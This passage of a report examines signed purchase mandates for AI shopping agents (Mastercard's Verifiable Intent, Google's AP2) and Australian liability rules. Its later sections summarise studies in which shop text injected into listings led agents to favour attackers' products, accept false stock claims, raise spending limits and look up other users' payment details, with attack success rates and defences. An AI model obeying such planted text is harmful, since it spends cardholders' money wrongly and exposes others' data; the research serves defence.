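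| 2. User to agent | The user's device | Immediate mode: the final cart and payment. Autonomous mode: the user's limits and the agent's public key | Immediate mode: about 15 minutes. Autonomous mode: 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3. Agent to network and shop (autonomous mode only) | The agent | The final payment details for the card network, and the final cart for the shop | About 5 minutes |

The credential provider is the organisation that vouches for the link between the person and the card, presumably the issuer or the card network.

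The layers form a chain because each one specifies the key that must sign the next. Layer 1 contains the public key of the cardholder's phone, so anyone who trusts the credential provider can check that this phone signed layer 2. In autonomous mode, layer 2 contains the agent's public key, so they can also check that this agent signed layer 3. A different agent that copied the cardholder's limits could not use them, because it would lack the matching private key. IETF's *SD-JWT VC* (2026), a draft standard for digital credentials, calls this established technique key binding.

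In immediate mode, the chain stops at layer 2. The cardholder has signed the exact cart and payment, and the agent only passes them on. Layer 2 doesn't name an agent's key in this mode because the cardholder hasn't delegated any decisions.

How long each layer lasts depends on what it permits. Layer 1 only identifies a person's device and card, so it can last for a year. A confirmed cart only needs to last until the shop receives it. Limits have to last long enough for the agent to search or wait, and 30 days would suit someone watching for a cheaper flight. A longer lifetime also adds risk, because a request stays usable until it expires, even if the cardholder has forgotten it or an attacker has taken over the agent holding it.

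Verifiable Intent also restricts what each party can see, through a technique called selective disclosure. When the phone signs layer 2, it can combine each detail with a random value, hash the result and sign the hashes instead of the details themselves. A party that later needs a particular detail receives it with its random value, computes the hash again and checks that it matches the signed one. The other details stay hidden. Without the random values, a bank could work out a hidden film title by hashing the title of every film now showing and seeing which one matched.

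The shop can therefore see the cart without receiving all the payment details, and the card network can see the payment without learning what was in the cart. Mobile ID World's *Mastercard and Google Put Passkeys at the Heart of AI Payments* notes that no single participant sees the full record. Card payments usually divide information this way, so no participant can routinely check the whole purchase against everything the cardholder asked for.

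### Two cinema tickets, from request to payment

Suppose that at noon on a Friday a cardholder asks an agent for two tickets to a film called *Night Ferry* on Saturday evening. They want to pay at most A$50, to buy only from a chain called Harbour Cinemas, and to give the agent 24 hours. The film and the chain are invented. In autonomous mode the purchase might go like this:

1. The cardholder's phone already holds layer 1, which the credential provider signed some months ago. It says nothing about cinemas and works for any purchase with that card.
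2. The agent's software turns the request into two draft mandates. The checkout mandate names Harbour Cinemas, the acceptable tickets and a quantity of two. The payment mandate names the card, gives Harbour Cinemas as the only business that may receive the money, and sets a maximum of 5,000 Australian cents.
3. The phone displays these limits. The cardholder approves them with a fingerprint, and the phone signs layer 2. Both mandates contain the agent's public key, and both expire at noon on Saturday.
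4. At three o'clock on Friday the agent finds two seats together at the 6.30 pm session on Saturday. They cost A$45 plus a booking fee of A$3. The agent puts them in a cart and gets the final details from the cinema.
5. The agent signs layer 3, which has two parts. The part for the card network contains the card, the payee, the total of A$48 and a transaction number. The part for the cinema contains the cart and a hash of it. The transaction number and the hash must be identical, so nobody can attach the payment to a different cart.
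6. The network and the cinema each check the signatures back to the credential provider, make sure that nothing has expired, and compare the final details with the limits they are entitled to see.
7. If everything matches, the payment continues to the issuer, which can still decline it.

The agent would still need something to pay with, such as an agentic token. Verifiable Intent records permission and does not move money.

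In immediate mode, the agent would search first. The phone would then display the 6.30 pm session, the two seats and the A$48 total, and the cardholder would sign that cart. There would be no limits to check and no layer 3. The cardholder could easily see whether it was the right film on the right evening, which is hard for software to establish in autonomous mode.

### Which limits software can check

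Mastercard distinguishes limits that software can enforce, such as the amount, the payee and the shop, from descriptive details such as a product's name, brand, colour or size. It calls the descriptive details "informational context". The cardholder signs them too, so any later change can be detected, but software doesn't have to check the purchase against them.

The specification's constraints document defines the enforceable limits. The developers of Revka, a program for running AI agents, have written code that mirrors this document, and it contains eight types of constraint. Two concern the cart: which shops the agent may use, and which items it may buy in what quantity. The other six concern the payment:

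- who may receive the money
- the minimum and maximum for one payment
- a total budget
- repeat payments that the shop manages, such as a subscription
- repeat purchases that the agent manages
- a reference that links the payment mandate to the checkout mandate

*Verifiable Intent* (Borthwick and Msebenzi, 2026), a proposal for extending the format, summarises the constraints document in nearly the same way. One of Mastercard's example scripts is described as covering all five constraint types, so the list may have grown to eight since Mastercard wrote the script. None of the eight types covers a film, a day or a time.

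Applied to the cinema request, the constraints give this result:

| What the cardholder asked for | How the mandate records it | Can software check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Two tickets | A quantity of two | Yes |
| At most A$50 | A maximum of 5,000 cents, in Australian dollars | Yes |
| From Harbour Cinemas | Lists of permitted shops and payees | Yes |
| *Night Ferry* | An item code and a title | Only if the cinema uses different codes for different films |
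| Saturday evening | An item code and a title | Only if the cinema uses different codes for different sessions |
| Within 24 hours | The expiry time of layer 2 | Yes, but this limits when the agent may buy, not when the film is on |

Whether software can check the film and the evening depends on how the cinema labels its tickets. Revka's software lists a code and a title for each acceptable item, but it receives only the codes and quantities of the items in the final cart, so it cannot compare titles. AP2 also matches items by code. A shop can make a descriptive detail checkable by including it in the code, as in AP2's example of a shoe whose code includes the women's size 9.

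If Harbour Cinemas gave every session its own code, the agent could list the codes for all the Saturday evening sessions of *Night Ferry*. A ticket for the Saturday matinee would then fail the check. If the chain instead sold every seat under one "adult ticket" code, the film and the time would appear only in descriptive text, such as the optional summary of the user's request that Revka's developers include in the checkout mandate. The agent could then buy two tickets to a different film on Tuesday, and every check would pass as long as the tickets cost no more than A$50.

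Session codes would help, but the agent would have to look them up before the cardholder signed, and the cardholder would be relying on it to match them to the right titles. The cardholder would see "*Night Ferry*, Saturday 6.30 pm" on the screen, while the software would later check only the code. If the agent had paired that title with the code for another session, both the cardholder and the software would approve the purchase. The software that displays the mandate could prevent this by getting the titles directly from the cinema.

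Listing several sessions creates a smaller problem. The cardholder wants two tickets for the same session, but a limit of "two tickets from this list" might also allow one for 6.30 pm and one for 8.45 pm. AP2's suggested matching method would accept that combination, although the protocol's description of the field seems to permit only one of the listed items.

If a cinema chain invented a new limit for session times to solve these problems, Borthwick and Msebenzi explain, the limit would block purchases until the other parties that check the mandate had added support for it. Under the constraints document, a party that finds an unknown type of limit in an autonomous mandate must reject the whole mandate. This rule is sensible because a program that skipped limits it did not understand might approve something the cardholder had ruled out.

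Borthwick and Msebenzi also make a broader objection, that the existing limits describe the purchase but not the circumstances in which it takes place. In their example, an agent with a valid mandate to buy shares tries to do so while the exchange has halted trading in them. They propose letting mandates also require a signed statement from an outside party, for instance that the market is open. This matters less for cinema tickets, since the cinema knows whether a session is going ahead and has little reason to sell seats for a cancelled one.

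Numerical limits work better. AP2's *Payment Mandate* allows a total budget for an agent's repeat purchases, so a person could cap each grocery order at $80 and the total at $200. Software can add up the payments and stop the agent at the cap, but it can't check whether the agent bought the groceries the household needed.

### Draft status and use in Agent Pay

On 20 April 2026, Mastercard still labelled the Verifiable Intent specification a draft, version 0.1, and its public code repository had 21 open issues. Mastercard maintains the specification but invites other organisations to contribute, and anyone may use it under an open-source licence.

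Dispute resolution is outside the specification's scope, though Fourez wrote that if a dispute occurred, all parties could rely on a clear audit trail "to resolve it quickly and fairly". A signed record could show that the cardholder set a limit of A$50 and that the agent paid A$48, but not who should bear the cost if the tickets were for the wrong film.

The specification also leaves out how a credential provider enrols people and how keys should be issued and managed. The whole chain depends on enrolment, because if a criminal persuaded the provider to link someone else's card to the criminal's phone, every later signature would be valid. Mastercard's payment passkeys, for which the issuer checks the cardholder's identity, are one way to fill this gap. The specification's summary requires a key on the user's device but does not specify a passkey.

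Mastercard states that Verifiable Intent uses no new cryptography. Revka's code uses P-256 keys, a common type, and the examples for AP2, with which Mastercard has aligned its format, use the matching signature algorithm, ES256. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. It names no algorithms, so it is unclear from the statement whether ES256 is affected.

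It is also unclear how widely Agent Pay uses Verifiable Intent. In March Fourez promised that "in the coming months" Mastercard would build it into the Agent Pay service that agents use to register a consumer's instructions. The Paypers' *Lobster.cash and Mastercard team up on AI agent payments* reports that one integration, with the agent payment service lobster.cash, includes it. As of December 2026, Mastercard does not appear to have announced that Agent Pay as a whole uses it, or that any Australian bank does.

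Shops will also have some say in how much cardholders can delegate. Fourez expects a shop that receives an autonomous order to look at the record and decide whether to ask for further confirmation. A cautious cinema could insist that the cardholder approve the final cart, even if the cardholder had signed limits allowing the agent to buy alone. If the cardholder did not answer in time, the agent might lose the seats.

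## When a validly authorised purchase is not what the cardholder wanted

If a cardholder complains that an agent bought the wrong thing, the bank or the shop could defend the purchase like this:

1. The agent is genuine. It is the registered agent that the cardholder chose to use.
2. The signatures are valid. The cardholder signed the limits, the agent signed the final cart, and nobody has changed either since.
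3. The purchase is within the limits.
4. Therefore the purchase is what the cardholder wanted.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises. Suppose the agent in the cinema example buys two seats to *Night Ferry* for Tuesday afternoon instead of Saturday evening. They cost A$46, which is within the A$50 limit, and if the chain uses one code for all its adult tickets, the purchase passes every other check too. All the premises are then true, but the cardholder has tickets for a time when they are at work.

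The premises establish that the cardholder permitted the purchase. For it also to be what they wanted, either the limits must cover everything they cared about, or the agent must choose well among the purchases the limits allow. Few people would write limits that complete, since the point of using an agent is to avoid spelling everything out. So the argument mostly depends on how well the agent chooses, which a signature doesn't show.

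A formula from Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, shows how little a price limit proves. The researchers, mostly at Microsoft, built a simulated market in which agents shop for customers, and scored each purchase as:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. Value is set at twice the usual price. If two Saturday tickets usually cost A$48, the right session is worth A$96 to the cardholder and leaves them A$48 better off. If the agent books the wrong session for A$46, the tickets are worth nothing to the cardholder, who is A$46 worse off even though the tickets were A$2 cheaper. A price limit checks only the price, not the fit. This all-or-nothing scoring suits cinema tickets better than groceries, where the wrong brand of pasta can still be eaten.

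The bank's argument is stronger if the cardholder confirmed the final cart, because they could have noticed the word "Tuesday". But the agent also decides what to show them. If it wrongly reported that Saturday had sold out, the cardholder might knowingly accept Tuesday and still miss the session they wanted.

An agent can go wrong through its own mistake, through the way a shop presents its products, or because somebody has deceived it.

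### Ordinary mistakes

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) measured how agents choose products in a mock online shop. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four, from categories such as toothpaste, staplers and fitness watches. The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken.

When the request stated a budget, colour or brand that only one product met, these models almost always chose it. They did worse when the request did not state the criterion. In one test the products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, and GPT-4.1 missed the cheapest about 9 per cent of the time. When one product had a rating just 0.1 stars above its otherwise identical rivals, Claude Sonnet 4 missed it in 28.7 per cent of trials. Larger differences in price or rating reduced the errors.

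The agents' task was easy because everything they needed was on one page. Bansal and colleagues had their agents search for a restaurant or a building contractor, exchange messages with the businesses' own agents, and pay. When the number of search results in the restaurant market rose from 3 to 100, the customers' total utility fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. The team ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it might do better at its normal settings. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found.

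### How shops present their products

Allouah and colleagues also shuffled the products' positions, attached badges at random, and varied prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They then fitted a conditional logit model, a standard tool in economics for explaining choices. It gives each product a score, U, that adds up the effects of its position, badges, price and other features. The probability that the agent chooses product j is:

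P(j) = exp(U of product j) ÷ the sum of exp(U) over all eight products

A badge that adds b to the score therefore multiplies the product's odds by e to the power b. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the badge "Overall Pick" added 1.897, which multiplies the odds by about 6.7. A product with a 10 per cent chance has odds of 1 to 9, which the badge raises to 6.7 to 9, or a 42.6 per cent chance. The same badge raised a 10 per cent chance to 24.3 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4 and 19.9 per cent with GPT-4.1. A "Sponsored" label slightly lowered the chance with all three models.

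Position had a large effect even though the researchers had shuffled it. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price. An agent with that bias could spend nearly A$50 on something available for A$25 further down the page and still be within the limit. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Cardholders could not easily learn to allow for the bias either, because model updates can change it. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash moved its preference from the bottom row to the top.

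A newer experiment, reported in *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), suggests that the effect is often smaller. The agent picked the first option in 56.3 per cent of 14,976 trials. The choices were apparently between two products, so chance alone would give 50 per cent. Among models whose choices depended on price, being listed first was worth at most 3.2 per cent of the price. For Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B, whose choices depended little on price, it was worth more than 80 per cent.

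The order in which offers arrived affected every model in Bansal and colleagues' market, while the order of the search results hardly affected the stronger ones. Agents accepted the first offer 60 to 100 per cent of the time and almost never took the third, so a business could gain more from answering quickly than from making a better offer.

Shops can also tailor their product descriptions to the agent. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI rewrite a product's description without inventing any features, then compared 200 trials before the change with 200 after it. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference. The average gain in a product's share of purchases was between 2.7 and 5.6 percentage points, depending on the model, but one rewrite raised a phone cover's share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's purchases by 23.6 points.

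Not every purchase influenced in this way is wrong. Someone who asks for "a decent stapler" may be happy with any of the eight, and people also favour items at the top of a page. But a shop that learns the biases of one popular model can use them to influence purchases by everyone whose agent runs on it.

A confirmation step may not remove an AI assistant's influence on what people buy. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises two experiments by Salvi and colleagues in which 2,012 people chose eBooks. When an AI assistant actively promoted randomly selected sponsored titles, people chose them substantially more often than when the titles were only placed prominently in search results, even though the final choice was still theirs. Salvi and colleagues found no clear sign of regret, as the groups did not differ significantly in how often people kept the book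 rather than taking a dollar.

### Deliberate manipulation

Prompt injection works because a language model reads its user's request and a shop's text together and cannot reliably separate instructions from information. The malicious instruction can be typed by the person using the agent (direct prompt injection) or planted by somebody else in material the agent will read, such as a product description (indirect prompt injection). Shopping agents are especially exposed to the indirect kind because they have to read product information from sellers who are strangers.

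Bansal and colleagues let some businesses in their market cheat with fake awards, invented reviews, false warnings about competitors and two strengths of prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was virtually unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, but under the stronger injection Gemini's agents gave the cheating restaurant an average of 1.6 of 3 possible payments. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent that restaurant every payment.

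In that market, the agent's decision led to payment without any signed mandate. Several 2026 security studies used Google's Agent Payments Protocol to test whether such mandates help.

### How AP2 works

AP2 is a set of rules for proving what a user authorised an agent to buy. Google published it in 2025 and, according to Bansal and colleagues, developed it with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. Mastercard has aligned its Verifiable Intent format with AP2, so research on AP2 is the nearest available evidence about Mastercard's signed records.

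Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, describe how version 0.2, released in April 2026, handles a purchase:

1. The agent puts together a cart, and the shop signs it.
2. Two mandates, one for the shop and one for the payment companies, each include a hash of the signed cart, which links them as in Verifiable Intent.
3. If the cardholder is present, they approve both mandates on a trusted screen. If they are absent, they have already signed "open" mandates containing their limits, and the agent signs "closed" ones for the final purchase.
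4. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandate and releases a token for that purchase.
5. The shop checks its own mandate and takes the payment.

AP2 does not change what the card network and the issuer do afterwards.

*Paying to Know* (2026) says AP2 aims to establish that a purchase "faithfully reflects its owner's intent", which is close to the bank's conclusion, but Google promises less. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) quotes AP2's security document, which calls preventing prompt injection "infeasible" and requires developers to treat every agent as a potential attacker. AP2 relies on the limits to keep the worst-case damage "strictly bounded". So Google accepts that an agent may buy the wrong tickets, but expects the limits to stop it from spending more than A$50 on them.

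### Attacks on AP2

Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, ran the first published prompt-injection tests of AP2. They built a shopping agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. When the product descriptions were honest, it never ranked an irrelevant product first. When one description was manipulated, it ranked the attacker's product first in all 10 trials, and in six of them the ranking clearly contradicted the request. In two of another 10 trials, a malicious user got the agent to expose someone else's data. This was a small test of one task on one model, but the signed mandates did not prevent the manipulation.

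Aviv and colleagues examined version 0.2 much more broadly. They divided a purchase into five phases, considered five ways of building an AP2 system, and listed 48 threats. They rated eight of these as high risk in at least one type of system. The rating averages a conventional severity score with a score for features specific to agents, then multiplies the result by 0.97 because nobody had yet seen the attacks in real use. For misleading material that reaches the agent before anyone signs, this gives (8.3 + 6.5) ÷ 2 × 0.97 = 7.2, just above the threshold of 7.0. Eight outside experts rated a sample of the threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings fell in the same band as the original scores. This agreement makes the ratings more credible but does not show how often such attacks would happen or succeed.

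No complete public AP2 system existed, so the team built its own and carried out attacks covering all eight high-risk threats. In one, a user asked for a camera costing at most US$50. Misleading information from the shop made a higher limit seem like a normal margin, a weakened internal check failed to block it, and the user approved a mandate for up to US$80. The shop then charged US$80 for the same camera. Because the signed limit itself was wrong, every later check compared the purchase with the wrong number.

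Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, looked for gaps in the rules themselves. They modelled AP2 and three other protocols:

- x402, which lets software pay for web resources
- the Machine Payments Protocol, which also builds payment into web requests
- the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which runs an agent's checkout on a shop's existing payment system

The study used Tamarin, a program that either proves a security property holds in every possible run of a model or finds a run that breaks it. Of its 86 cases, 46 reproduced known problems or served as calibration, and 40 were new findings, including 10 in AP2. For each violation, the team added the missing rule to the model and proved that the property then held.

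One AP2 finding was that the mandate-checking software could, in some circumstances, accept a different shop with the same displayed name and website as the permitted one. Other payment systems might still catch the substitution. The researchers say that their 40 findings are not 40 flaws in live products. They reproduced all 13 new x402 findings in Coinbase's software, but only five also appeared in both of the other implementations they tested.

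The bank's argument would fail even if all these gaps were fixed. Of the properties Jiang and colleagues list, the one closest to the cardholder's wishes requires the agent's choices to stay within the user's mandate, and the Tuesday tickets do.

### A defence that compares the cart with the listing

Louck and colleagues tried to protect the agent's decision as well as the signed transaction. They ran Google's sample AP2 system, version 0.2, with invented users and a dishonest shop, and tested three kinds of attack through the shop's product text. Their defence, A-VIP, stops the agent from naming whose payment details it requests, and checks every line of the cart against the product and price that the shop displayed. The rates below are for the Gemini Flash-Lite models that Google's samples use or will move to.

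| What the attack made the agent do | Success without the defence | What the defence did |
|---|---|---|
| Look up another user's payment details | 90 per cent of 50 trials | Blocked it |
| Build a cart that did not match the listing | 56 per cent of 50 trials | Blocked it |
| Choose a dearer product because of a claim about stock or a replacement model | 73.3 per cent of 90 trials | Could only ask the user to confirm |

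The researchers improved the wording of the attacks over several rounds before measuring the final rates. In the first round, only 32 per cent of attempts to look up someone else's details succeeded. The table therefore shows the results of a persistent attacker rather than an average dishonest shop.

A-VIP blocked the first two attacks without rejecting any legitimate purchases, because it compares identities and numbers rather than assessing the shop's language. An extra filter that did inspect the language wrongly flagged 12 per cent of legitimate cases in a stress test, and attackers could often evade it by rephrasing.

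The attack that uses a false claim about stock is the closest to the cinema problem. The shop gives the agent a reason to prefer the more expensive product, but no instruction to buy it, and the agent then buys a real product at its displayed price. The cart matches the listing, so A-VIP's structural checks accepted all 68 manipulated carts they were given.

Louck and colleagues added a rule for this case. If the user has set no budget and the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest match, the agent must ask the user first. The rule caught all 68 carts, but it also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests in which the more expensive product was right and the user had stated no budget. It interrupted none of the eight such requests with a budget, because a budget counts as permission to spend that much. The A$50 limit in the cinema example would therefore prevent the rule from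 applying. Even without a limit, the rule would not catch a wrong session that was also the cheapest.

Choosing a better model might help, but price and reputation don't reliably show how vulnerable a model is. The claim about stock worked on all 17 Google models tested, at rates from 23.3 to 73.3 per cent, and the expensive Pro models were among the more vulnerable. It worked on GPT-5.5 in 41.1 per cent of trials and on Claude Opus 5 in only 1.2 per cent. Claude Opus 5 often checked availability with the shop before accepting the claim.

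Google's consumer assistant had the same weakness. It rejected the claim in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat, but followed the most effective versions in all 12 trials when it read them on a web page. Google accepted the separate flaw involving other users' payment details as a moderate-severity bug and began work on a fix.

None of these experiments tested Agent Pay, Matilda or an Australian bank's systems, and no published security test of Agent Pay appears to exist. Mastercard's software may not share the flaws in AP2's sample software. But a purchase with a valid signature can probably still be a bad choice under Agent Pay, because it also lets a language model read shops' text before buying. Aviv and colleagues did not measure what card networks and issuers might catch after an AP2 check had failed.

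### What the payment networks can say in reply

Card networks can argue that several safeguards together make unwanted purchases rare, small and correctable, without claiming that the cardholder wanted every validly authorised purchase.

Spending limits are the best supported of these safeguards. Louck and colleagues applied the limits from one of AP2's sample agents to the outcomes of successful attacks. A list of permitted payees stopped all 634 attempts to send the money elsewhere, and a ceiling at the requested price stopped all 534 inflated charges. But the ceiling allowed all 597 carts with an unrequested extra item, because the total had not changed. Limits also have to be set, and Google's sample agent for purchases with the cardholder present left them empty. A person who sets a tight limit can lose at most A$50 on the cinema trip, although small losses could add up if the agent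 shops every week.

Fraud scoring is less useful here because the issuer looks for payments that do not fit the cardholder's habits, and A$46 at a cinema fits most people's, whichever session it pays for. Aviv and colleagues also found that AP2's sample software let the agent supply some of the information used to assess risk without checking its source, so a criminal running their own agent could make a stolen card look safe.

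Final confirmation is the safeguard most likely to catch the Tuesday tickets, since the cardholder knows which day they wanted. Bansal and colleagues also favour keeping people involved, particularly when a lot is at stake. But frequent requests for confirmation remove much of the convenience.

*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) offers a compromise in which the agent asks only when there is reason for doubt. A second, cheaper model reads the shopper's stated concern and the product information, but not the instruction to complete the purchase. If it finds too little support for buying, the agent must ask the shopper to confirm. This check could catch the mismatch between "Saturday evening" and "Tuesday, 2 pm". It might do worse against a false claim about stock, because it would read the same false information as the agent.

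An audit trail helps only after the purchase. If the Verifiable Intent record includes the words "Saturday evening", an investigator could see the mistake immediately. If the mistake came from a false claim about stock, the request, listing and cart may all match. The investigator would then need to know what the agent read before it chose, which AP2's mandates do not record. Aviv and colleagues recommend that protocols attach the relevant parts of what the agent read to the signed record, or refuse the purchase if they are missing.

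## Who bears the loss under Australian rules

An audit trail may show why an agent booked Tuesday instead of Saturday, but somebody still has to pay for the unwanted tickets. Australian rules treat three kinds of loss differently:

- An unauthorised payment is one that the cardholder did not permit, such as a thief's purchase with a stolen card number.
- An authorised payment for the wrong thing is one that the cardholder did permit, but that bought something they did not want. The shop may have sent the wrong item, or the cardholder may have clicked on the wrong date.
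- A scam is a deception that leads the cardholder to make the payment themselves, for example at a fake shop.

When people shop for themselves, knowing who made the payment and whether anyone lied to them is usually enough to decide who bears a loss. An agent makes both facts harder to interpret. Suppose a prompt injection causes an agent to spend A$48 on tickets from a fake cinema. The cardholder permitted the agent to buy tickets, so the payment looks authorised. But a criminal chose the purchase, as with a stolen card. The criminal also used deception, as in a scam, but it worked on the software rather than the cardholder.

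At least four sets of rules could apply:

| Rules | What decides the claim | Who may have to pay |
|---|---|---|
| ePayments Code | Whether the cardholder authorised the payment | The issuer |
| Mastercard's chargeback rules | Whether the dispute fits one of the permitted reasons | The shop, through its acquirer |
| Australian Consumer Law | Whether a business supplied what it promised and described it honestly | The shop, or possibly the company that runs the agent |
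| Scams Prevention Framework | Whether a bank, telecommunications company or digital platform did enough to combat a scam | That business |

### The ePayments Code

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services, sets out who pays for unauthorised electronic payments, including online card purchases, in its *ePayments Code* (2022). The Code is voluntary, but a bank that subscribes must promise in its customers' terms and conditions to comply, which makes the Code part of the contract. Most banks, credit unions and building societies subscribe, according to ASIC's *ePayments Code* web page. CBA and Westpac both do. A customer who rejects the bank's decision can complain to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), a free and independent dispute service.

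The Code defines an unauthorised transaction as one "not authorised by a user". It excludes payments that the user makes, and payments by "anyone who performs a transaction with the knowledge and consent of a user". The second exclusion clearly covers a daughter who uses her father's card with his consent, but it is unclear whether "anyone" includes a program. A bank could avoid that question by arguing that the cardholder made the payment and used the agent as a tool, like a web browser. Either way, the dispute would depend on whether permission for an agent to shop covers everything the agent then buys, and the Code has no rule about that.

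Cardholders are not liable for an unauthorised payment that needs only an "identifier", such as a card number, and no passcode or device. The definition includes tokens generated from an identifier, so an agentic token probably qualifies, although ASIC wrote the definition three years before Mastercard launched Agent Pay. Cardholders who give an agent their card number do not lose this protection, because the Code does not require them to keep the number secret.

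However, the Code forbids users to voluntarily disclose passwords and texted codes, which it calls "passcodes", to anyone, even a relative. A user who gave their internet banking password to an agent such as OpenClaw could be liable for the whole loss, up to the account's limits, if the bank proved that the disclosure contributed to an unauthorised payment. An exception applies if the bank promotes, endorses or authorises the service that needs the password. A bank does not endorse a service merely by using it for its own purposes, so CBA's part in the January trial would not have triggered the exception.

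Passkeys do not fit the Code's categories well. The Code describes a passcode as a password or code that the user must keep secret, but the user of a passkey never sees the private key. If AFCA treated a passkey as a passcode, a cardholder might have to pay up to A$150 of an unauthorised payment that required one, which could be the whole price of a pair of cinema tickets. A cardholder who had clearly not contributed to the loss would owe nothing.

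### Progress towards a mandatory Code

ASIC described its 2022 update as an "interim measure" on the way to a mandatory Code, according to the law firm Clayton Utz's *ASIC updates the ePayments Code*. The Code was still voluntary four years later, when the Australian Treasury (2026) consulted from 12 March to 9 April on draft legislation that includes a power to make a revised, mandatory version. Treasury's fact sheet, *Regulation of Payment Service Providers* (2026), stated that the government would introduce the legislation in 2026. It is unclear whether the bill has reached Parliament.

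Even if the bill passed quickly, the position would not change soon. In the exposure draft, *Treasury Laws Amendment Bill 2026* (2026), the relevant schedule starts 12 months after the bill becomes law, so if that happened in December 2026, the schedule would start in December 2027. The bill also only creates the power, and the Australian Treasury has left the review of the Code's contents to a second round of reforms, which would be the natural place to settle how the Code applies to agents.

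The reforms could also bind businesses that the present Code does not. The legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2026) says a mandatory Code would set minimum standards for payment service providers as well as banks. Many more of these providers would need a financial services licence, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Australia's payments system to be overhauled*. A company that runs a shopping agent might count as a payment service provider if it initiates payments, but probably not if it only fills in a checkout form and leaves the payment to others.

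### Chargebacks and the Australian Consumer Law

A chargeback is the reversal of a card payment after a dispute, under the card network's rules. The cardholder complains to the issuer, which sends the dispute through Mastercard to the acquirer. The acquirer takes the money back from the shop, which can contest the claim with evidence. If the two banks still disagree, Mastercard can decide between them.

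Mastercard permits chargebacks only for certain reasons, mainly that the cardholder did not authorise the payment, that the goods or services never arrived or did not match their description, or that the amount was wrong. The deadline is usually a few months. The Code gives people six years to report an unauthorised payment to their bank, so they can still do so long after the chargeback deadline has passed.

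The shop usually bears the loss from a fraudulent online payment, but the issuer bears it if it has checked the cardholder through 3-D Secure. A shop that followed Mastercard's advice to skip that check for certified agents would take on the risk of fraud, unless Mastercard also made issuers bear the loss for agentic payments.

Chargeback rights belong to the card issuer, not the cardholder. The Code therefore forbids a bank to charge a customer more for an unauthorised card payment than the customer would have owed if the bank had used those rights. A bank that misses the deadline for a chargeback bears the resulting loss. If the bank does pursue one, the customer need not pay the disputed amount until the dispute ends. This limit on liability covers only unauthorised payments, so it doesn't protect a customer whose agent had permission to buy but bought the wrong thing.

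The Australian Consumer Law covers the purchase itself, however the customer pays. Goods must be of acceptable quality and match their description, and businesses must provide services with due care and skill. The law also prohibits misleading conduct. It gives no right to a refund for a change of mind, though many shops offer one.

These rules probably apply to the company that runs the agent as well as to the shop, since both supply a service. If the agent ignores "Saturday" in a simple request, the company has arguably failed to provide its service with due care and skill, a guarantee it cannot exclude in its terms. The claim would be new, though, and few people would go to a tribunal over A$46. It would also be harder to prove if the request was vague.

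It is less certain how the ban on misleading conduct applies when software reads the shop's claims. If a shop falsely says a cheaper camera has sold out, a cardholder whose agent relied on that claim would have a reasonable case against the shop, because the claim is false whether a person or software reads it. Hidden text that instructs an agent to choose a product is harder to judge, because an instruction is neither true nor false, but a court could still find the conduct as a whole misleading.

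### The Scams Prevention Framework

ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework* page describes enforceable duties for banks, telecommunications providers and digital platforms to prevent, detect, disrupt, report and respond to scams. The government's designation of the first businesses took effect on 23 May 2026, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). These businesses had to join AFCA by 1 September, but most of their duties begin only on 31 March 2027. The framework therefore offers little help to anyone whose agent pays a fake shop in December 2026.

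After that date, a victim will be able to seek compensation if a regulated business has not met its duties. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026) lists civil penalties of up to A$50 million per contravention and a private right to sue for damages. The government has also consulted on automatically compensating victims for verified scam losses under A$3,000, without a full investigation, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). Most purchases people are likely to let an agent make cost less than A$3,000, so this proposal could matter more to them than the rest of the framework.

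The main doubt is whether deceiving an agent counts as a scam. The legislation defines a scam, roughly, as a deceptive attempt to engage a consumer that would cause loss or harm if it succeeded. A fake cinema website built to attract people easily fits this definition, even if an agent visits it first. Text that only software can see fits less well, although the criminal is still trying to get a consumer's money and the law covers indirect attempts.

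### The agent spends more than the limit

In the earlier example, the cardholder asks for two tickets to *Night Ferry* for at most A$50. If the agent pays A$80, the better reading of the Code is that the payment was unauthorised, because the cardholder consented to spend no more than A$50. On that reading, the issuer must refund the cardholder. It may recover the money from the shop through a chargeback, or bear the loss itself.

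The result depends heavily on where the cardholder set the limit. If the limit was in Mastercard's agentic token, the payment should not have gone through, and the cardholder could easily show that something had failed. A mandate signed under Verifiable Intent would help the cardholder nearly as much. But if the cardholder only typed "no more than $50" into a chat, the bank would see a genuine agent with a valid token and no sign of a limit. The bank could compare the cardholder to someone who lends a card to a friend and then complains about how much the friend spent. AFCA might accept the chat as evidence, but the cardholder would be in a weaker position.

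The Code also does not cover partial refunds, so it is unclear whether the bank would owe the whole A$80 or only the A$30 above the limit. A full refund would be generous to a cardholder who went to the film, but the Code treats a transaction as either authorised or unauthorised.

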